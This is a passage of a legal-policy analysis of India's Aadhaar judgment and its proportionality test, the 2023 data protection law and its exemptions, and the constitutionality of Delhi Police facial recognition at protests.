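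Khosla and Padmanabhan think this was the wrong comparison because Aadhaar is a means of delivering food, and the right to food does not include a particular identity system. They are right, since poor families were entitled to subsidised grain before Aadhaar existed. The judges should have compared delivery with Aadhaar to delivery by other means. Weighing the right to food itself makes almost any condition on receiving food look justified.

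The majority's answer on exclusion has the same problem. The Authority claimed its biometric matching was 99.76% accurate. The petitioners calculated that the remaining failures could affect 2.76 million people, some of whom might lose food or pensions because their fingerprints had worn away. Sikri answered that abandoning Aadhaar would make the other 99.76% suffer. This assumes they would receive nothing, or much less, under any other system. However, the majority recorded the Attorney General's undertaking that nobody entitled to a benefit would lose it because authentication failed, and it recommended rules for proving identity in other ways.

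Enrolment in the Aadhaar database is formally voluntary, but the majority accepted that it "virtually becomes compulsory" for anyone who needs welfare. People who don't need welfare are freer to refuse, although the majority also upheld the law linking Aadhaar to tax numbers.

### What the majority upheld, struck down or narrowed

| Provision or measure | What the majority did |
|---|---|
| Section 7: Aadhaar as a condition of welfare | Upheld it for targeted welfare schemes, but excluded school admission and exam bodies, and barred officials from denying children benefits for lack of a number |
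| Section 33(1): disclosure by court order | Narrowed it, so that the person concerned gets a hearing and can challenge the order |
| Section 33(2): disclosure for national security on the order of a Joint Secretary | Struck it down, but let Parliament replace it with a rule involving a more senior official and a judicial officer |
| Section 57: use of Aadhaar for other purposes | Required a law for each such purpose, and struck down private companies' use of authentication under a contract |
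| Five-year archive of authentication records | Struck it down and limited retention to six months |
| 2017 circular requiring people to link mobile numbers to Aadhaar | Quashed it, because no law supported it |
| Rule requiring people to link bank accounts to Aadhaar | Struck it down as disproportionate |
| Section 139AA of the Income Tax Act: linking with tax numbers | Upheld it |

The reader of the 2017 blog post was therefore right about bank accounts and SIM cards and wrong about tax.

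Proportionality decided fewer of these points than the list suggests. The majority rejected the mobile circular and the use of Aadhaar under private contracts because no law supported them, so they failed the legality requirement, on which the 2017 judges had never disagreed. The bank rule most clearly failed proportionality itself. It would have locked people out of their existing accounts if they did not supply an Aadhaar number. Four of the five judges rejected it, while Bhushan would have kept it because he thought giving a number once was not an undue burden.

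The majority also applied something like a necessity test to the archive. The judges saw no reason to keep the records for five years and thought six months "more than sufficient". They did not make this kind of comparison for the database as a whole.

### The dissent and the concurrence

Chandrachud held that, privacy aside, the Act failed because the government had passed it as a Money Bill, a type of financial legislation in which Parliament's upper house has a limited role. He thought the Act covered far too much besides financial matters to qualify, while the majority held that section 7 was its core and the other provisions were incidental.

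On privacy, Chandrachud accepted the State's aim but put the burden of justifying the means on the State. In his view, the State had failed to show that something less intrusive than biometric authentication would not serve its purposes. Neither he nor Kaul had addressed who bears this burden when setting out their tests in 2017. The majority in effect put it on the petitioners when it held the lack of an alternative against them.

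He also found that section 7 reached too many services, that no independent regulator oversaw the Authority, and that a person with access to the records could build a profile of someone's life. He would have barred any use of the data for a year and then ordered its destruction unless Parliament had by then passed a new law that met his objections.

Reddy criticises Chandrachud's opinion too. Chandrachud recorded Gujarat's answer to the smart-card proposal but did not assess smart cards as an alternative, so Reddy thinks his conclusion on proportionality "does not really hold up". This goes a little too far, because if the State bears the burden, a judge can rule against it without designing a replacement. Still, Chandrachud should have explained why Gujarat's answer was inadequate. The petitioners' smart cards would also have used biometrics, so they were not quite the alternative he had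 in mind.

Bhushan discussed the smart cards but refused to compare them with Aadhaar. In a passage Reddy quotes, he wrote that it was "not the Court's arena" to debate alternative mechanisms, because the choice belonged to the legislature. Reddy points out that Bhushan had earlier described proportionality as requiring the "least intrusive means". A judge cannot apply that requirement without looking at other means. Bhushan's caution about second-guessing Parliament on technology is understandable, but it only justifies giving the government's evidence some weight, and he left out the comparison altogether.

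### Disagreement about the facts

Smriti Parsheera, who co-wrote the 2017 analysis, assessed the judgment almost immediately in a Scroll.in article with Rishab Bailey, a fellow researcher at the National Institute of Public Finance and Policy. They wrote that the majority had built on the 2017 test by adding detail to proportionality. They described the 2017 test's proportionality requirement as a rational nexus between objectives and means, and did not mention the European standard that the 2017 analysis had announced in its introduction.

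They were mainly concerned about the evidence, finding that the majority had relied "rather heavily" on the government's submissions about how little data Aadhaar collected and how well the Authority protected it. They also worried that the judges differed so much on how the system worked, what safeguards it had and whether less intrusive alternatives existed.

The judgment bears them out. The majority based its findings on data protection partly on a PowerPoint presentation by the government's side. The majority accepted that the Authority received no IP address or location when someone used Aadhaar. The petitioners argued that the Authority did receive an IP address and could use it to estimate where the person was, citing a technical document the Authority had published in February 2017. Chandrachud concluded that the records could reveal where someone had used Aadhaar over the previous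 five years.

The judges also disagreed about exclusion. Chandrachud relied on official figures, including the government's Economic Survey for 2016–17, as evidence that eligible people were losing benefits. The majority said that the government disputed the petitioners' studies and that nobody had tested them, and it would not strike down an Act on that basis.

These disagreements matter more than the differences in legal wording. If the Authority cannot tell where people use their numbers, the intrusion is fairly small and Aadhaar has a good chance of passing the balancing stage, but if it can, the same test applied with the same care might lead to the opposite result. Independent experts could have examined at least the question about IP addresses. Bailey and Parsheera suggest that more research and openness while the government was developing Aadhaar might have helped. This seems right,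 since by 2018 the system before the judges already covered most of the population.

### How later courts used the test

Kamil calls the majority's mixture of German, Canadian and academic approaches the "hybrid model". She argues that it is too complex to be clear, and that Indian courts had largely ignored it in later cases by 2022. The majority's reasoning supports the first criticism. Sikri adopted Bilchitz's method but did not list the alternatives to Aadhaar or compare their effects. He relied almost entirely on balancing, which he had identified as a weakness of the German test.

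However, a court can ignore the hybrid model and still apply proportionality. In Internet and Mobile Association of India v. Reserve Bank of India (2020), for example, the Court found a violation of the freedom to carry on a trade or occupation because the authorities had not considered alternative measures.

The Court was much less demanding in Noel Harper v. Union of India (2022), a challenge to restrictions on foreign funding for non-profit organisations. Parliament had banned recipients from passing foreign money to other organisations and required them to receive it through a single bank branch in New Delhi. The Court upheld both rules. In *Confused and Confusing*, published by Law and Other Things, Shagun Bhargav and Siddharth Sunil argue that the judges examined only whether the government had a legitimate aim, and accepted with little evidence that organisations had misused foreign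 money. They suggest that checks on how organisations spent transferred money would have restricted small charities less than a complete ban.

Noel Harper also involved Aadhaar. The amended law required office-holders of organisations seeking registration to supply their Aadhaar details, and the Court held that they could supply a passport instead. Bhargav and Sunil say the Court left out the necessity stage, but a necessity test would probably have produced the same result on this point, because a passport also proves identity and spares people from using a number they may not want.

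The Court applied proportionality more fully in its 2024 ruling on electoral bonds, which let donors fund political parties without public disclosure. Kanishk Srinivas's *Analysing ADR v. UoI*, published by Law and Other Things, describes how the Court applied the stages of the test in order. When the scheme failed a stage, the judges assumed for the sake of argument that it had passed and went on to the next. This made their reasoning easier to check than the single paragraph on necessity in the Aadhaar case.

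The electoral bonds case also involved two competing rights: voters' right to information and donors' right to informational privacy. The Court used "double proportionality" for such conflicts. Under this test, a court considers for *each* right whether the measure is suitable for furthering that right, whether it is the least restrictive and equally effective means of doing so, and whether its impact is disproportionate. The judges found that the scheme had "no nexus" with voters' right to information.

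Srinivas objects to treating failure at any one stage as decisive. For example, a law requiring election candidates to disclose their relatives' assets serves voters but does not further the relatives' privacy, so it would fail immediately. He wants courts to consider all the stages together before deciding. This is a sensible correction, because a law that protects one right often has to restrict another.

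The 2024 double proportionality test would have made the Aadhaar majority's reasoning harder to defend. Sikri treated the case partly as a conflict between privacy and the right to food. If a court applied the test strictly to that conflict, Aadhaar could fail at the suitability stage because a central biometric database does not further privacy. Even under Srinivas's milder version, the judges would have had to compare how Aadhaar, smart cards and other ways of delivering food would each affect both rights.

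## Data protection law and facial recognition after the ruling

In 2017, Bhandari and colleagues wrote very little about data protection beyond reporting Chandrachud's call for a law and Kaul's worries about companies and profiling. They did not mention facial recognition or discuss what the law should contain. Smriti Parsheera later wrote about both subjects without her three co-authors.

### Why the right needs a statute

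If a shopping app sold a customer's purchase history to an insurer, she would struggle to sue the app for breaching Article 21, because fundamental rights mainly bind the State. She would need an ordinary law that gives the app a duty, and a regulator or court that can enforce it. In 2017, India had only a weak law of this kind. Parsheera (2020), in *Facial recognition technologies in India*, explains that the Information Technology Act of 2000 and its rules gave some protection to sensitive data such as biometrics, but bound only companies and were inadequate in scope and enforcement.

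A statute also helps against the State, even though Article 21 already binds it. Without one, a person has to find out about an intrusion, go to court and argue that it is disproportionate. A statute can make officials justify each use of data before anybody sues.

Five of the nine judges supported a duty to protect privacy against private parties, but Indian courts do not order Parliament to pass laws, so the duty had no deadline. Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, almost six years after the ruling.

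Protections against the State weakened between the first draft of the law and the 2023 Act. In July 2018 a government-appointed committee under B.N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge, proposed a draft that required police processing of personal data to be "necessary and proportionate". The government's 2019 bill exempted the prevention and investigation of offences from that requirement, and from the requirement that processing be fair and reasonable. Parsheera gave the example of a ban on gatherings in an area, which would make every peaceful protester there an offender and let the police use the exemption to identify the whole crowd from student cards, driving licences and passport records. The government withdrew that bill in 2022, but the 2023 Act has no necessity requirement for police processing either.

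### What is in force in December 2026

The government issued the rules under the Act in November 2025 and set a timetable for bringing the Act into force in stages:

| Start date | What starts |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | The provisions creating the Data Protection Board, which is to enforce the Act, and the change to the Right to Information Act |
| November 2026 | Registration of consent managers, companies through which people can give and withdraw consent |
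| May 2027 | Companies' main duties, individuals' rights, the fines and the exemptions for state agencies |

On this timetable, the shopping app's customer still has to rely on the 2000 Act in December 2026. From May 2027 the app will need her consent or another ground listed in the 2023 Act, and the Board will be able to fine it up to 2.5 billion rupees for the most serious failures. But in Live Law's *When State Watches Protest*, Anuradha Singh and Ayush Chaudhary wrote in August 2026 that the Act was still largely unenforced because no Board was operating.

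State agencies will have much more freedom than the app. The central government can exempt any agency it names from the whole Act, on grounds such as national security and public order. Anyone who processes data to prevent, investigate or prosecute an offence is exempt from most duties but must still keep the data secure. State bodies also do not have to erase personal data after they finish using it.

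The government argues that police cannot ask a suspect for consent and that officials cannot collect consent forms after an earthquake. This is a good reason to exempt them from seeking consent, and often from giving notice, but not to let an exempt agency collect more data than it needs, since a limit on collection would not warn any suspect. The 2025 rules impose such a limit on state bodies that process data for subsidies and benefits, so the government evidently thinks officials can work with one.

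It is harder to say whether the exemptions themselves fail the privacy test. The intrusion happens when an agency uses a separate power to collect data, and the agency must then satisfy Article 21 whether or not the data protection law applies. Parsheera made this point about the 2019 bill. She thought the police should have to ensure that each use is proportionate, and that the bill would shift this burden to the people challenging them. Petitioners would therefore probably do better to challenge a particular use of an exemption than the exemption in general. An agency also cannot treat its exemption as legal authority for surveillance, because the exemption only frees it from duties under the data protection law, and it still needs a law that authorises the intrusion.

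### The Right to Information Act and the Supreme Court challenges

The 2023 Act also amended section 8(1)(j) of the Right to Information Act, which Indians use to obtain government records. Officials could previously refuse to release personal information that was unrelated to public activity or would unjustifiably invade someone's privacy, unless the larger public interest justified its release. Since November 2025, the section has simply exempted personal information. Roy reports in *Can there be blanket ban on disclosure of personal information?* that petitioners have challenged the removal of the public interest exception, and that the Supreme Court has said it will have to balance the right to information carefully against privacy.

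The government responds that section 8(2) still allows officials to release exempt information when the public interest outweighs the harm. This makes the change less drastic. But the exemption now applies whenever a record concerns a person, which covers an official's qualifications or the names on a list of welfare recipients. Under the old clause, officials had to consider whether releasing the record would invade anybody's privacy.

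The Court weighed the same two rights in the electoral bonds case, where it asked whether a measure restricted each right as little as possible. The government may find that difficult to show here, because the old clause was a less restrictive alternative and officials had applied it for about twenty years.

Twenty-one news publishers, including Network18 and NDTV, have brought a separate challenge, according to The News Minute's *SC seeks Union govt response to media body’s petition* (2026). They object that the 2023 Act has no exemption for journalism. For example, a reporter who keeps a leaked list of a minister's property deals is processing personal data, and the minister is unlikely to consent. The publishers' counsel told the Court that this amounts to pre-censorship, as Roy and Chatterjee (2026) report in *Ambani, Adani-linked media groups among petitioners challenging data protection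 law*.

On 27 October 2026 the Court asked the government to respond, including to the publishers' request to suspend the provisions in the meantime. It listed the case for 17 November with the pending challenges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SC Notice to Centre on Plea Challenging Data Protection Law* (2026).

### Parsheera's work on facial recognition

Facial recognition software turns a picture of a face into measurements and compares them with stored ones. It can check whether a person is who they claim to be, as when someone unlocks a phone, or search a database to identify an unknown face. The second use worries Parsheera most when the police do the searching.

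Parsheera's working paper for the Data Governance Network, *Adoption and regulation of facial recognition technologies in India*, appeared in 2019, and she summarised it in her January 2020 article. In June 2019 the National Crime Records Bureau had invited bids for a national system to identify criminals, missing people and unidentified bodies. The tender listed passport photographs, police records and "any other image database available with police / other entity" as sources. The Bureau later described a narrower project, but Parsheera thought a system of this size would gradually acquire new uses anyway.

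She concludes in the article that mass police use of facial recognition, even under the exemptions in the 2019 bill, would "fall foul" of the tests in the 2017 judgment. She states this in one sentence, without working through each element of the tests. She argues in more detail that accuracy alone cannot justify the technology. Even a perfect system could discourage people from speaking or protesting, so the authorities should have to show in each context that using it is suitable and proportionate. This argument fits the test well, because a more accurate system serves the State's aim better but can also intrude more.

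Parsheera later studied accuracy. In *Cinderella's shoe won't fit Soundarya*, Jain and Parsheera (2021) tested four commercial tools, from Microsoft, Amazon, the Chinese company Face++ and the Indian company FaceX, on photographs of Indian election candidates. Candidates must file their age and gender with the Election Commission, so the researchers could compare the software's estimates with official records. Their dataset had 32,184 entries, according to a summary by Parsheera and Jain (2023).

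| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Finding a face in the photograph | Microsoft's tool had the highest error rate, 3.17%, or more than a thousand faces |
| Classifying gender | Every tool made more errors on women than on men; the worst rate for women was 14.68%, from Face++ |
| Classifying people recorded as third gender | No tool classified them correctly |
| Estimating age to within ten years | The tools failed on 14.3% to 42.2% of faces |

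Face++ did much worse on Indian women than it had on women of other nationalities in earlier studies, so a buyer in India cannot rely on a foreign audit. But the researchers did not test whether the tools could match a face to a name, which is what the police want them for. A tool that misjudges a woman's age might still recognise her. The results are also five years old, and developers can reduce such errors. In *Breaking the Global North Stereotype*, Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues (2024) used simple retraining methods to cut the gap in accuracy between men and women from 50% to 1.5% in one setting. The audit is a reason to test each system on Indian faces before using it, but it can't show how well the police's current software works.

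### The Telangana case

In January 2022, an activist in Telangana asked the state's High Court to review police use of facial recognition. Police had told him to take off his COVID mask so they could photograph him, Biometric Update reported.

His case reduces the legality question to which law, if any, lets an officer photograph a person in the street. Parliament passed the Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act a few months after he filed his petition. The Act lets police take biometric measurements from people who are convicted, under arrest or otherwise within the criminal process, so it would not obviously cover an officer who stops a passer-by. In their August 2026 article, Singh and Chaudhary mention no ruling from the Telangana High Court and treat the constitutional question as open.

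### The test applied to the Delhi Police

In July 2026 students protested at Jantar Mantar in Delhi over a leaked medical entrance examination. The Delhi Police brought a vehicle with cameras on a mast, and photographs showed officers with smart glasses and handheld scanners. A.A. Rahim, a member of Parliament, asked the Supreme Court to stop such surveillance at peaceful assemblies until Parliament passes a law on it. The student activist Aishe Ghosh brought a similar case in the Delhi High Court. On 13 August the Supreme Court agreed to hear Rahim's petition along with earlier ones, according to The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026).

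The police replied on 18 August. Roy reports in *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests* that they called the system a legitimate and proportionate way to keep public order, prevent crime and protect life and property. They said it looked only for people with criminal records and had identified 2,873 of them between 20 and 26 July.

Rahim argues that neither the 2022 Identification Act nor the police's standing orders on protests authorise scanning a crowd. The police answer that they hold the biometrics of people with records under statutory provisions. Those provisions may well justify the database, but they do not justify the cameras, because to find one listed person the software has to measure the face of everyone who walks past, and most of the others have never been within the criminal process.

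The government has also answered this objection by citing a Cabinet note as the basis for the national system. The Carnegie Endowment (2020), a research organisation, rejected the note as a procedural document, not a law. The police could also rely on their general duty to keep order. However, the 2018 Aadhaar majority quashed the order to link mobile numbers because no law supported it, even though that order was in writing and applied to everyone. Legality is the weakest part of the police's case, and a court that rules against them on it need not consider the other parts.

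The police should pass the legitimate aim test, because preventing crime is on Chandrachud's list of legitimate aims and the Constitution allows restrictions on assembly in the interests of public order. Rahim points out that the police had earlier described facial recognition as a way of tracing missing people and identifying the dead, but a change of purpose does not make the new purpose illegitimate. The change matters more for the legality test. The Delhi High Court directed the police in 2018 to use the technology to find missing children, and Parsheera reports that they identified close to 3,000, but an order about missing children cannot authorise surveillance of a protest.

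Past evidence that police facial recognition works well enough is weak. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the Delhi system's accuracy was below 1% in August 2019. Parsheera cites a study of London police trials in which researchers could verify only 8 of 46 potential matches. She also cites US government tests from 2018 in which the best algorithms were nearly perfect, but others had error rates above 50% in one scenario. Police software has probably improved since then, so a court would need figures for the system used in July 2026.

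The police's figure of 2,873 people means little without an error rate. Suppose the cameras scanned 100,000 people who were not in the database. If the software wrongly flagged one in a thousand of them, about 100 of the 2,873 identifications would be mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one in a hundred, about 1,000 would be mistakes, more than a third of the total. Correct identifications also have to serve the aim of keeping the peace, and knowing that a man in the crowd faces a fraud charge does not obviously help with that. The police would probably still meet the rational nexus requirement, because spotting even a few people with a history of violence could help.

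Facial recognition can be unfair even when it makes no mistakes. Researchers who studied the Delhi Police's cameras wrote in ThePrint that the system can discriminate against Muslims because police stations are unevenly spread across the city. If a group lives where there are more police and more cameras, the software will check its members more often.

The police could use a narrower database. They say theirs is already narrow because it covers serious offences and leaves out matters such as traffic fines, but it includes people who have only been accused. The police also told the Court that 92 of the 2,873 people identified were linked to more than ten cases each. A list limited to those 92 would have produced 97% fewer identifications, and a list of people with a record of violence at public events would fit the aim even better.

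Neither list would spare the rest of the crowd, because the cameras would still have to scan everyone. The police could avoid that by recording the protest and searching the footage only for people who committed an offence there. They might object that this comes too late to prevent anything, a fair point under the strict German version of necessity, but they would then need evidence that live scanning had prevented something at Jantar Mantar. Singh and Chaudhary compare live scanning with phone tapping, which requires an order against a particular person or line. They would want a judge or another independent body to approve any live scanning in advance.

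The police say the system does not create or keep profiles of everyone at the site. If this is true, the intrusion is much smaller, but protesters have no obvious way to check. Rahim says the police admitted, in reply to an information request, that they had not assessed the effect on privacy. His lawyer told the Court that private companies hold the data. Rahim wants the authorities to disclose the databases and contracts, and to let people see and delete their data.

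In R (Bridges) v. Chief Constable of South Wales Police (2020), which Singh and Chaudhary discuss, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales held the force's use of live facial recognition unlawful for a similar reason. The court found that the rules left individual officers too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where, and that the force had not properly checked whether the software was biased by sex or race.

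India's data protection law will not fill this gap when its main duties begin in May 2027. The police can use the exemption for preventing offences, and as a state body they will not have to erase the data. If Parliament wants to allow facial recognition at protests, it will need a separate law that covers at least who may go on the list, who approves each use and when the police must delete the footage.
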